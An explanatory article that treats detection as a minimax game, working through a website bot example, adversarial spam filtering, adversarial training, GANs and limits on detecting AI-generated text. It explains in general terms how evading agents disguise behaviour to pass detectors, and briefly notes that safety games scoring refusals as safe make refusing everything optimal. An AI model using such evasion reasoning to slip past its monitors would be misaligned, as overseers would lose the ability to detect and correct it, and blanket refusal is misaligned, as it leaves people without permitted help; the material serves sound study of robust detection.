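# Detection as a minimax game: what the model assumes about detector and evading agent, and where it fails

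## Detectors, errors and two-player games

In computer security and statistics, detection means deciding which of two sources produced an observed behaviour. For example, a mail filter separates spam from ordinary mail, and a website tries to tell automated visitors from people. The defender runs a detector, a rule that flags or passes each visitor, message or input. The agent is the party that produces the behaviour or content and wants it to pass. Legitimate users are everyone whose behaviour should pass.

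The agent can respond to the detector, unlike a disease in a blood sample. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) mentions a spammer who changes how often certain words appear in a message, and an owner of fraudulent Twitter accounts who collects followers so that the accounts look normal. A common way to model this contest is as a minimax problem, an idea from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The detector chooses the rule that minimises a loss, assuming the agent will then do whatever makes that loss largest. The solution gives a recommended rule and the largest loss that rule can incur. Both depend on assumptions about the two sides, some of which hold up much better than others.

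### Two kinds of error

A detector makes a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags a legitimate user, and a false negative when it passes the agent. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of the agent's cases that it passes. The proportion of agents among flagged visitors depends on both rates and on how common agents are in the traffic.

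Statistics has treated the two errors as a pair since Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They sought a "rule of behaviour" rather than a way to learn whether a particular hypothesis is true. Such a rule rejects the hypothesis if some quantity computed from the data exceeds a threshold and accepts it otherwise, and is judged by how often it errs in the long run. If the hypothesis is "this visitor is legitimate", then rejecting it when it is true is a false positive and accepting it when it is false is a false negative. A defender can easily reduce false positives by flagging fewer behaviours, but this lets more agents through. Neyman and Pearson observed that one can rarely eliminate both errors, and cited Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a conviction should require. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or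 to acquit the guilty depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals, and they left the balance between the two errors to the investigator.

A defender can balance false alarms against missed detections by giving each false alarm a weight and adding the weighted total to the harm done by agents that pass. If the agent's behaviour followed a fixed pattern, the defender could minimise this sum by flagging a behaviour only when letting it through would do more harm than the false alarms from flagging it. In Neyman and Pearson's theory, likewise, each alternative hypothesis assigns fixed probabilities to the data, and the data do not react to the choice of test. Once the agent reacts to the detection rule, past data no longer determine the false negative rate, because the rule affects what the agent does next.

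### A website with three request rates

In game theory, a game consists of players, a strategy set for each player (the options the model allows), and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. In a zero-sum game, there are two players and one side's gain always equals the other's loss, so a single table of numbers describes the whole game. In the standard form set out in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022), one player picks a row while the other picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the maximising player's gain and the minimising player's loss.

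Suppose a website observes only whether a visitor sends requests at a slow, medium or fast rate. An agent, perhaps a program that copies the site's price list, gains 1 if it passes at the slow rate, 2 at the medium rate and 4 at the fast rate, and 0 if the detector flags it. Legitimate users are slow with probability 0.72, medium with 0.18 and fast with 0.10. The detector's loss is the agent's gain plus 10 times the false positive rate.

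The numbers are invented, but the weight of 10 follows from the assumption that one visitor in eleven is an agent. Ten legitimate users arrive for every agent, and each false alarm adds a loss of 1, so all losses are averages per agent visit. Dritsoula and colleagues use the same weight in their game: (1 − p)/p times the loss from a false alarm, where p is the probability that a visitor is an attacker. With p = 1/11 and a loss of 1, this comes to 10. Unlike the agent here, their attacker keeps its reward even when detected and incurs a separate penalty for detection. This fits a malicious app that does its damage before the store removes it but, as they point out, not spam that a filter stops before anyone reads it.

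In the zero-sum version of the example, the agent's payoff equals the detector's entire loss, including the loss from false alarms, even though a program that copies prices gains nothing from them. This doesn't change the agent's best rate against a given rule, because the detector's choice alone determines the loss from false alarms. If the agent's payoff leaves out that loss, the game is what game theorists call almost zero-sum, and it has the same equilibria as the zero-sum version.

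A fixed rule is a list of the rates to flag. With three rates, there are eight possible lists, and the table gives the detector's loss for each.

| Rates flagged | False positive rate | Loss if agent is slow | Loss if agent is medium | Loss if agent is fast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| fast | 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | **3** |
| medium | 0.18 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
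| medium, fast | 0.28 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| slow | 0.72 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| slow, fast | 0.82 | 8.2 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| slow, medium | 0.90 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| all | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best fixed rule flags only fast visitors. The agent's best response is to visit at the medium rate, which gains it 2. False alarms add 10 × 0.10 = 1, so the detector's total loss is 3. Flagging medium visitors as well would push the agent down to the slow rate and reduce its gain to 1, but false alarms would add 2.8, for a total loss of 3.8.

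If the detector must use a fixed rule that the agent knows, its best choice is to flag only fast visitors. The agent then goes at the medium rate, but this pair of choices is not stable. Against an agent that always goes at the medium rate, the detector does better by flagging medium visitors, which loses 1.8 in false alarms, than by letting the agent gain 2. The agent would then go fast, the detector would go back to flagging fast visitors, and the agent would return to the medium rate. At every entry in the table, at least one side would do better by switching. Dritsoula and colleagues report the same for most of the interesting cases of their game, because the agent can completely evade any fixed rule and the detector can make detection certain against any fixed behavior.

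Now reverse the order and let the agent reveal a fixed rate first. If it reveals slow, the detector passes slow visitors and loses 1. If it reveals fast, the detector flags fast visitors and again loses 1, all of it in false alarms. If it reveals medium, flagging costs 1.8 and passing costs 2, so the detector flags and loses 1.8. The most the agent can force on the detector from this position is therefore 1.8. (An agent out only for its own gain would reveal slow, and pass with 1.)

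The maximin, here 1.8, is the largest loss the agent can force when it has to choose first. The minimax, here 3, is the smallest loss the detector can guarantee when the agent responds to its choice. In every zero-sum game the maximin is at most the minimax. Karlin and Peres (2015) explain in *Game Theory, Alive* that one player can guarantee gaining at least the maximin, and the other can guarantee losing no more than the minimax. If the maximin were larger, any round of play would break one of the two guarantees. With fixed choices the inequality is usually strict, as it is here, where the loss differs by 1.2 depending on who chooses first.

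### Mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

Randomising closes that gap. A player who randomises uses a mixed strategy, which draws a choice at random with set probabilities, rather than a pure strategy, which is a single fixed choice. Von Stengel states the convention that the opponent may know the probabilities but not the option drawn.

Karlin and Peres introduce the idea with a small betting game. A hider puts either one gold coin in the left hand or two in the right, and a chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. With pure strategies, the hider can limit the loss to 1 by always using the left hand, while the chooser cannot guarantee winning anything. If the hider instead uses the left hand with probability 2/3, a chooser who picks left wins one coin with probability 2/3, and a chooser who picks right wins two coins with probability 1/3. Both choices win 2/3 of a coin on average,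 so the hider has cut the maximum expected loss from 1 to 2/3. The chooser can guarantee the same average by picking left with probability 2/3.

For the website, the simplest mixture is to flag fast visitors with some probability q and pass everyone else. The agent then gains 4(1 − q) on average at the fast rate and 2 at the medium rate, while false alarms add 10 × 0.10 × q = q to the detector's loss. At q = 0.5 the agent gains 2 at either rate, and the detector's loss is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Any other q gives a larger loss, because the agent goes fast when q is below 0.5, for a loss of 4 − 3q, and stays at medium when q is above 0.5, for a loss of 2 + q.

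Dritsoula and colleagues prove two facts about their game that also hold here and make it easy to check whether a more elaborate mixture over the eight rules would do better. The payoffs depend on the mixture only through the probability of flagging each behaviour, and for any set of flagging probabilities, some mixture of the rules produces it. So the detector can choose a cap g on the agent's average gain, then choose the flagging probabilities that enforce the cap with the least loss to itself.

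- With g between 2 and 4, only fast visitors need flagging, with probability 1 − g/4. The total loss is g + (1 − g/4) = 1 + 0.75g, which falls as the cap comes down and reaches 2.5 at g = 2.
- With g between 1 and 2, medium visitors need flagging too, with probability 1 − g/2 and at a cost of 1.8 times that. The total is 2.8 − 0.15g, which rises as the cap comes down, to 2.65 at g = 1.
- Below 1 the detector has to flag slow visitors as well, who make up most of the legitimate traffic. The total is 10 − 7.35g and climbs steeply to 10.

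The minimum is 2.5, at a cap of 2, and the only mixture that reaches it is to flag fast visitors half the time and nobody the other half.

That the agent can also force 2.5 is an instance of a general theorem. The mathematician Émile Borel had suspected, according to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, that some games would show a gap between the two figures even with mixed strategies. For finite games von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved otherwise. Write L(x, y) for the average loss when the detector uses mixed strategy x and the agent uses mixed strategy y. Then for every two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have finitely many pure strategies, there is a number V such that

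max over y of min over x of L(x, y) = V = min over x of max over y of L(x, y).

V is the value of the game. The condition of finiteness matters, since a game with infinitely many options can lack a value.

Von Stengel lays out a proof of the minimax theorem that also gives a method of calculation. Against a known mixture, no random response beats the best pure one, because the payoff to a random response is an average of the payoffs to pure ones. The detector therefore needs to find the probabilities x and the smallest number v such that no single option gives the agent more than v. This is a linear program because it minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The agent needs to find the probabilities y and the largest number u such that no single rule holds the detector's loss below u. This is also a linear program, and the two are duals, meaning that the same table generates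 both, with rows and columns exchanged. By the duality theorem of linear programming, two dual programs have equal optimal values when both have solutions that satisfy their constraints, so u = v.

### The agent's mix and the equilibrium

To find how the agent can force an average loss of 2.5, let it be slow, medium and fast with probabilities s, m and f. The detector knows these probabilities and, at each rate, chooses the option with the smaller average loss. At the fast rate, it can let through an average gain of 4f or lose 1 in false alarms. The corresponding losses are 2m and 1.8 at the medium rate, and s and 7.2 at the slow rate.

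The agent divides one unit of probability among the three rates. Probability on the fast rate raises the detector's loss by 4 per unit until 4f reaches 1, at f = 0.25. Beyond that point the detector flags fast visitors, so extra probability there adds no loss. The medium rate is next best, raising the loss by 2 per unit up to m = 0.9, so the agent puts the remaining 0.75 there and none on slow. The detector's loss is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, as the theorem requires.

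Put the two mixtures together and neither side can improve:

- The detector flags fast visitors half the time. The agent's average gain is 1 if it is slow, 2 if it is medium and 2 if it is fast. Every mixture of medium and fast gives it 2, and any use of slow gives it less.
- The agent is medium with probability 0.75 and fast with probability 0.25. Flagging nobody loses the detector 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and flagging fast visitors loses it 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Flagging medium visitors, alone or together with fast ones, loses 2.8. Any rule that flags slow visitors loses at least 9.7.

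A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined it for any number of players and any payoffs, and proved that every finite game has one in mixed strategies. He also noted that in two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the minimax theorem, and each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Neither has to hold in games that aren't zero-sum. The website example has only one equilibrium, so there is no question of which one to expect.

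At this equilibrium, the false positive rate is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. The detector catches the agent only when the agent goes fast and the coin comes up for flagging, which happens with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the false negative rate is 0.875. The detector's best strategy still halves the agent's gain, from the 4 it would get by going fast with no detector to 2, mostly by making the fast rate less attractive rather than by catching agents. The false negative rate does not reflect this reduction because it counts an agent that evades detection at the medium rate the same as one that evades it at the fast rate.

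### A guarantee and a prediction

The solution admits two readings, and they need different things to be true.

The minimax guarantee limits the detector's average loss. If the detector flags fast visitors half the time, its average loss is 2.5 when the agent is medium or fast and 1.5 when the agent is slow, so no mixture of the three speeds can push it above 2.5. This bound holds whether the agent is clever, careless or acting at random. Karlin and Peres call this kind of choice a "safety strategy". The guarantee requires that the entries in the table are right and that the agent doesn't see the coin before it moves. It covers the average over many visits, so the loss on a single visit can be higher.

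The solution can also be read as a prediction that agents will choose the medium rate with probability three quarters and the fast rate with probability one quarter. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) distinguish between using an equilibrium as advice and using it as a forecast. As advice, it passes what they call an announcement test, because if all players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. As a forecast, it needs an explanation of how players reach it, either by calculating it or by adjusting over time to what the others do. Holt and Roth report that behaviour in experiments converges quickly to equilibrium in some games, but that equilibrium is a persistently poor predictor in others. The forecast doesn't require any individual agent to randomize, since a mixed strategy can also describe a population in which three quarters of the agents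 run at the medium rate and a quarter at the fast rate.

The forecast in the website example is also weak because medium and fast give the agent the same payoff against the detector's half-and-half strategy, so the agent has no reason to prefer a split of 75 to 25 over 50 to 50 or 100 to 0. The split holds because the detector is free to respond. The detector would gain by always flagging fast visitors if more than a quarter of agents went fast, and by flagging medium ones if more than nine tenths were medium. If its operator rarely revises it or never measures what agents do, the mix can drift anywhere between medium and fast without changing the agents' payoff or the detector's loss, which stays at 2.5.

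A defender who confuses the two readings can lose the guarantee. Suppose the defender measures the traffic and finds agents split 75 to 25, as the theory predicts. Against that split, flagging fast visitors doesn't reduce the loss, which is 2.5 with or without the rule. If the defender then switches the rule off to spare legitimate users the false alarms, going fast becomes every agent's best choice, and the loss rises to 4.

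## How detection is written as a minimax problem

The website example fits in a table because it has only three behaviours and eight rules. An email described by which of 1,000 words it contains can take 2^1000 forms. These are too many to list, so a model of spam filtering needs a general description of the agent's options, such as a penalty for each change to a message or a limit on the total amount of change. The main formulations differ mostly in that description and in what they hold fixed while the two sides choose.

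### A price on every change

One of the earliest models comes from Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*. Legitimate mail follows one fixed distribution and undisguised spam follows another. The detector chooses a rule C that labels every possible message. The agent chooses a plan A that turns each spam message x into a disguised version A(x), and it cannot touch legitimate mail. Each side maximises its own average payoff:

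- The detector's payoff for a message depends on the true class and the label, minus the cost of measuring whatever features the rule uses.
- The agent's payoff for a spam message depends on whether it passes, minus W(x, A(x)), the total cost of the changes.

The detector starts with naive Bayes, a standard spam filter that gives each feature a score according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If gap(x) is the amount by which a flagged message exceeds that threshold, the agent's problem is to

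minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total fall in score ≥ gap(x).

Finding the lowest-cost disguise is an integer program, because the agent either makes each change or doesn't. Suppose a message is 3 points over the threshold and added text costs 0.1 per character (the scores here are invented). Adding "linguistics" lowers the score by 3.2 and costs 1.1. "Syntax" lowers it by 2 and costs 0.6, and "verb" lowers it by 1.2 and costs 0.4. Adding both "syntax" and "verb" therefore lowers the score by the same 3.2 for 1.0, so that pair is the lowest-cost disguise. The agent uses it only if it costs less than the agent gains by passing. With many features, the search becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so Dalvi and colleagues round the scores and build up a solution one feature at a time.

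To account for the disguises, the detector then recalculates the probability of seeing each message x′ from a spammer. It adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the agent would have turned into x′. The probability of seeing x′ from a legitimate sender stays the same. A message that only just passes the old filter now looks suspicious, because a lot of disguised spam also only just passes it.

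Dalvi and colleagues tested this on two collections of email. Ling-Spam, the one with more detailed results, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 for each message that passed. In one scenario it could add words, losing 1 for each. In another it lost 0.1 per added character, and in a third it could replace words with synonyms, losing 1 for each replacement. The detector gained 1 for each correct label and lost 1 for each missed spam message. For each false alarm it lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run. The table gives the number of spam messages missed, out of 481, when the detector lost 10 for each false alarm.

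| What the spammer can do | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94 | – |
| add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the adapted filter regained all of the lost detections. False alarms also fell, from two to none in the scenarios with added text and from two to one with synonyms. Spammers who disguise their mail rarely send it unaltered, so the adapted filter can pass legitimate messages that resemble undisguised spam.

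In these results, each side responds only once. The agent responds to a filter that it assumes does not account for it, the detector responds to that agent, and the agent never responds to the new filter. In the website example, the same procedure would end with the detector flagging medium visitors. Its loss would be 1.8, rising to 5.8 once the agent went back to the fast rate.

Dalvi and colleagues ran the email contest for more rounds, on the simplifying assumption that the agent treats each new filter as another naive Bayes filter. When the agent evaded by adding words, the detector's payoff kept alternating between two values. Words that the agent adds in one round become common in spam, so the next filter stops counting them as evidence of legitimate email. The agent then drops them, and a round later the filter counts them as evidence of legitimate email again.

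They left open whether such games have an equilibrium in general, and what form it would take. They did state a theorem that an equilibrium always exists in the special case where every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message. The obstacle in the general case is the number of rules, since n yes-or-no features allow 2^n messages and each rule is a choice of which messages to flag.

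Later papers disagree about what kind of game this is. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) lists it as zero-sum and is wrong to say that both sides play equilibrium strategies. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) more accurately describes the method as the first two steps of a sequence of best responses. The zero-sum label is nearly right. The payoffs don't sum to zero, because a false alarm lowers only the detector's payoff, by at least 10, and the penalty for changing a message lowers only the agent's. But false alarms depend only on the detector's rule, and the penalty depends only on the agent's plan. A spam message that passes gains the agent 20 and lowers the detector's payoff by 2, from 1 to −1. Dividing the agent's payoffs by 10 puts the two sides on the same scale, and the game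 is then almost zero-sum.

### A limit on the changes

The worst-case form omits the agent's payoff. It specifies which changes the agent can make, attaches no penalty to any of them, and assumes the agent makes the one that most reduces the detector's performance.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, applied this to missing features. Their detector gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present. The agent can delete up to K features from each example. Training chooses the weights w that solve

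min over w of [ ½‖w‖² + C × Σ max over deletions of hinge loss ].

The sum runs over the training examples. The first term penalises large weights, and C sets how much errors matter relative to that penalty. The hinge loss is zero when the score is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1, and grows linearly as the score falls below that margin. It is a surrogate loss, a smooth or nearly smooth function used in place of the number of errors, which is hard to minimise directly.

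The inner maximum is easy to find, since the most harmful deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. For example, a spam message might contain four words that indicate spam, with weights 5, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 8. If K = 1, the agent can lower the score to 3 by deleting the first word. If each word has weight 2 instead, the score is still 8, but one deletion lowers it only to 6. Training against the worst deletion therefore spreads the weight over many features. Globerson and Roweis replaced the inner maximum with an equivalent minimum, which turns the problem into a single quadratic program that standard software can solve.

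They trained their detector on only 50 emails at a time and compared it with a support vector machine, the usual method that minimises the same loss without deletions. On a public spam collection, the detector made fewer errors even with no deletions. On one author's own mail, it did better for up to about 20 deletions, after which neither method beat always guessing the more common class.

In this formulation, the worst case applies to every example, including legitimate mail. That makes sense for dead pixels in a camera, one of the cases that motivated it, because a fault can affect any image. It makes less sense for spam, because ordinary correspondents aren't trying to get flagged. The equivalent assumption for the website would be that every legitimate user moves to whatever rate the rule flags. Any rule that flags anyone would then lose at least 10 in false alarms, and the best rule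 would be to flag nobody, for a loss of 4. Li and Vorobeychik instead let only the malicious examples change, and call the zero-sum worst case "overly conservative".

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the worst-case form that became standard for neural networks:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is an input such as an image, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The agent adds a change δ from a permitted set S, which in the paper's experiments lets every pixel shift by up to a small fixed amount. The data distribution, the correct labels and S stay fixed. The network's parameters are set first, and the agent, knowing them, picks the δ that gives the highest loss for each input. In the website example, this order gives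 a loss of 3 when the detector uses a fixed rule, while a randomising detector can reach 2.5.

If the loss after the inner maximum is small, no permitted change can fool the network. Mądry and colleagues present this guarantee as the main advantage over defences built against particular attacks. It depends on finding the maximum, which they approximated by repeatedly nudging the image in the direction that raises the loss. It also covers only the changes in S, so if S contains only small changes to pixel values, the guarantee doesn't extend to a rotated image or a different photograph.

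In 2017 their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained this way with ordinary ones. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10 gets 75.28% of images right under a standard set of attacks. On unaltered images it gets 93.6% right, while the best ordinary network gets 99.5%. For a detector, part of that lost accuracy would be false alarms on legitimate users.

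A larger S widens the guarantee but usually makes the detector worse. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi report this in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, drawing on their earlier work on support vector machines. Detectors trained against an agent that could move malicious inputs anywhere lost accuracy when the real attacks were mild. When the agent's changes had to leave the attack useful, the resulting detectors did well against both mild and severe attacks.

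### A generator against a discriminator

In the third formulation the agent doesn't modify anything. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train a generator G to produce artificial examples, such as images, and a discriminator D to tell them from real ones. Their aim was a good generator, and the detector was a means to it. The objective is

min over G of max over D of V(D, G), where V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

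- D(x) is a number between 0 and 1, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real.
- E_x[log D(x)] is an average over real examples. An estimate of 0.9 for a real example contributes −0.11, and an estimate of 0.1 contributes −2.30. This term penalises false alarms, and G does not appear in it.
- G(z) is the generator's output when it receives random numbers z. Different z give different outputs, so choosing G amounts to choosing a whole distribution.
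- E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))] is an average over generated examples. It is close to 0 when the discriminator recognises them as artificial, and falls without limit as D(G(z)) approaches 1. This term penalises missed detections.

The discriminator maximises V and the generator minimises it. Reversing the sign of V gives a detector's loss, which the detector minimises and the agent maximises, as in the other formulations. The two averages in V have equal weight, as if half of all traffic were artificial. The website example gives false alarms ten times the weight.

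The distribution of real examples is fixed. The generator's only task is to produce examples that pass as real, and none of its choices carries a penalty of its own. If it can produce any distribution, the solution is for it to match the real one exactly.

In the formula, the generator chooses first and the discriminator responds optimally, the reverse of the worst-case form. Training a new optimal discriminator after every change to the generator would have taken too much computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated, with one small step for each network in turn. Early in training, the discriminator easily spots artificial examples and D(G(z)) is close to 0, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and gives the generator little guidance. They suggested having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. At D(G(z)) = 0.01, the slope of the original expression is about 1 in magnitude,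 and the slope of the replacement is 100. Both versions reward the generator for raising D(G(z)), but with the replacement its gain no longer equals the discriminator's loss.

### The formulations side by side

| | Dalvi and colleagues | Worst-case change | Generator against discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses | a disguise for each spam message | a permitted change to each input | a distribution of outputs |
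| Who moves first | an ordinary filter, then the agent, then the new filter | the detector | the generator in the formula; they alternate in training |
| Must the agent still achieve something? | only indirectly, through the cost of changes | only indirectly, through the limit on changes | no, beyond passing as real |
| Do false alarms count? | yes, at a chosen price | yes, and legitimate inputs change too | yes, with the same weight as misses |
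| Are payoffs exactly opposed? | no, but the game is almost zero-sum | yes | yes in the formula, no with the replacement objective |

The worst-case form is appropriate only if the detector and the evading agent compete over the same loss. Neural networks are trained on a surrogate loss, whereas the agent tries to cause an actual error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual surrogate voids the robustness guarantees and proposes giving each side its own objective.

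The false-alarm row can determine which defence is optimal. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sets up a zero-sum game between a language model that writes harmful requests and one that answers them, and proves that the answers are safe at equilibrium. The proof relies on counting a refusal as safe. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) points out that refusing every request is then an optimal defence in games that score only malicious requests. Similarly, if false alarms added nothing to its loss, the website's detector would flag everyone, since that would bring its loss to 0.

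Some recent designs fill the gaps in the table. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector of malicious instructions hidden in text against a simulated attacker that must evade it and still complete its own task. The training puts a separate weight on false alarms. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives attacker and defender separate rewards, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

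### What a minimax reading assumes

The solution of such a model describes a real contest only if most or all of the following assumptions hold. Some are needed only to predict the agent's behavior, while others are needed even for the bound on the detector's loss.

1. **Opposed payoffs.** Whatever the agent gains, the detector loses, apart from terms that only one side's choice affects. The bound survives if this is false, but the agent may behave quite differently from the forecast, and another rule may then do better.
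2. **The right order of moves.** The model matches who commits first and what the other side sees before responding. If the detector randomises, the agent may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.
3. **Complete options.** The agent's strategy set contains everything the real agent can do. A bound calculated for 20 added words doesn't cover a spammer who adds 40 or sends a picture of the text.
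4. **Knowledge and skill.** The defender knows how much harm each behaviour does. To predict the agent's behaviour, the model also needs an agent that knows the detector well enough to find its best response. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both sides know all of each other's costs and payoffs, and concede that this is unlikely in practice.
5. **Stable legitimate users.** Legitimate behaviour keeps the distribution that the defender measured, whatever rule the detector adopts and whatever the agent does. Otherwise the false positive rate in the model is wrong.
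6. **A solution that can be computed.** The defender can find the minimax strategy, or get close enough for the bound to hold approximately. With eight rules this takes a few lines of arithmetic. With a neural network on each side, training may stop somewhere else.

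## When the agent can copy legitimate behaviour

Of the three formulations, only the game between generator and discriminator lets the agent choose its whole distribution of behaviour without penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues solved it by first finding the best discriminator for a fixed generator, then the generator that does best against that discriminator.

### The optimal discriminator

Write p(x) for the probability that a real example is x, and g(x) for the probability that a generated example is x. The discriminator can give every x its own output D, so it can maximise the objective one x at a time. Each x contributes

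p(x) log D + g(x) log(1 − D).

The slope of this expression in D is p(x)/D − g(x)/(1 − D). It is positive when D is small, negative when D is large, and zero at

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)),

which is the probability that x is real if half of all examples are. Suppose that some feature, say a certain turn of phrase, appears in 60% of human texts and 50% of generated ones. The best output is then 0.6/1.1 = 0.55 for a text with the feature and 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for a text without it.

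Substituting D* into the objective gives a function of the generator alone. Goodfellow and colleagues show that this function equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. A generator that can produce any distribution therefore minimises the function only by copying the real distribution exactly, and D*(x) is then one half for every x.

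When the agent can copy legitimate behaviour, the detector can only guess. If half the traffic is artificial and both kinds of error are equally bad, a coin toss is as good as any rule. Otherwise, the best rule is to give every visitor the same label, whichever gives the lower expected loss. On the example website, an agent that copied legitimate users would be fast on only 10% of visits. Flagging fast visitors would then reduce the detector's loss by 0.4 but add 1 in false alarms, so it should flag nobody.

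Training succeeds, by its own standard, when the discriminator has become useless, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) also notes. Stopping early leaves a discriminator with some skill, but only against that generator as it was when training stopped. The derivation also doesn't determine the discriminator's output for an x that neither source produces, so an agent that behaves unlike either source could get any score. In practice a generator network can represent only a limited family of distributions, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge, and under that limit the game may have no equilibrium.

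### Accuracy and distance

Most copies are imperfect. How well a detector can do against them depends on the total variation (TV) distance between the distributions of legitimate and copied behaviour, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

Suppose a detector flags every x in some set A. Its false positive rate is P(A), the probability that a legitimate item falls in A. Its false negative rate is 1 − G(A), where G(A) is the same probability for a generated item. If the two kinds of item are equally common, the average error is

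½ [P(A) + 1 − G(A)] = ½ [1 − (G(A) − P(A))].

The best A makes G(A) − P(A) as large as possible, and by definition that maximum is TV. Therefore

best accuracy at equal odds = ½ + ½ TV.

In the example, the detector should flag texts that lack the feature. These are 50% of generated texts and 40% of human ones, so TV is 0.1 and the best accuracy is 55%. Schnell stresses in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) that this limit comes from what the detector observes, not from its algorithm. A better classifier can get closer to 55% but can't exceed it.

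Assuming that human and generated texts are equally likely favours the detector. If there are ten human texts for every generated one, a detector that flags nothing is right 91% of the time, and the absence of the feature is far too weak a sign to justify a flag.

Many detectors give each item a score and leave the threshold to the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more generated items but also flags more legitimate ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of generated items caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen generated item scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

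Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

area ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The bound holds because, at every threshold, the share of generated text caught exceeds the false positive rate by at most TV, and that share can't exceed 1. The right-hand side is the area under the highest curve that obeys both limits. For TV = 0.1, it is 0.595. The one-feature detector reaches only 0.55 because it has just two possible scores. An area of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, and catching 90% of generated text while flagging 1% of human text requires at least 0.89.

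The bound holds for any two distributions, so it doesn't by itself predict that detection will fail. Sadasivan and colleagues get that prediction by assuming that more advanced language models come closer to human text. They tested this assumption in two settings. In the first, small networks learned artificial sequences of three tokens, which let the researchers calculate the distance exactly. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, after collapsing its vocabulary into five groups. The distance fell with model size in both settings, but neither closely resembles a modern model writing an essay, and Sadasivan and colleagues concede that estimating the true distance for text is extremely hard. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and calls detection "a transient phenomenon" that lasts until models approximate human writing well enough.

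### Many items from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often sees more than one item, such as hundreds of posts from a suspicious social media account. If the items are independent draws from the same source, the detector can treat the batch as one observation. As the batch grows, the distance between the two distributions of batches approaches 1 and the error shrinks exponentially, provided the single-item distance is above zero.

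In 100 independent texts from one source, the feature appears in about 60 if the source is human and about 50 if it is a generator, with a typical variation of about 5 in each case. The best rule flags the source as a generator if 55 or fewer texts have the feature. This rule catches 86% of generators and passes 82% of humans, for an accuracy of about 84%. With 400 texts, the expected counts are 240 and 200, the typical variation is 10, and accuracy rises to about 98%.

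According to Chakraborty and colleagues, detection requires on the order of 1/TV² items, so halving the distance quadruples the number. That is right for a difference like this one, but some differences can be detected with fewer items. If a tenth of generated texts contained a phrase that no human ever wrote, TV would again be 0.1, yet checking 44 texts from each generator would catch 99% of generators with no false alarms.

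The estimated area for the best detector grows when it can compare longer stretches of text. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, it rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. The 0.97 is probably too high, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample and so look unique to one side.

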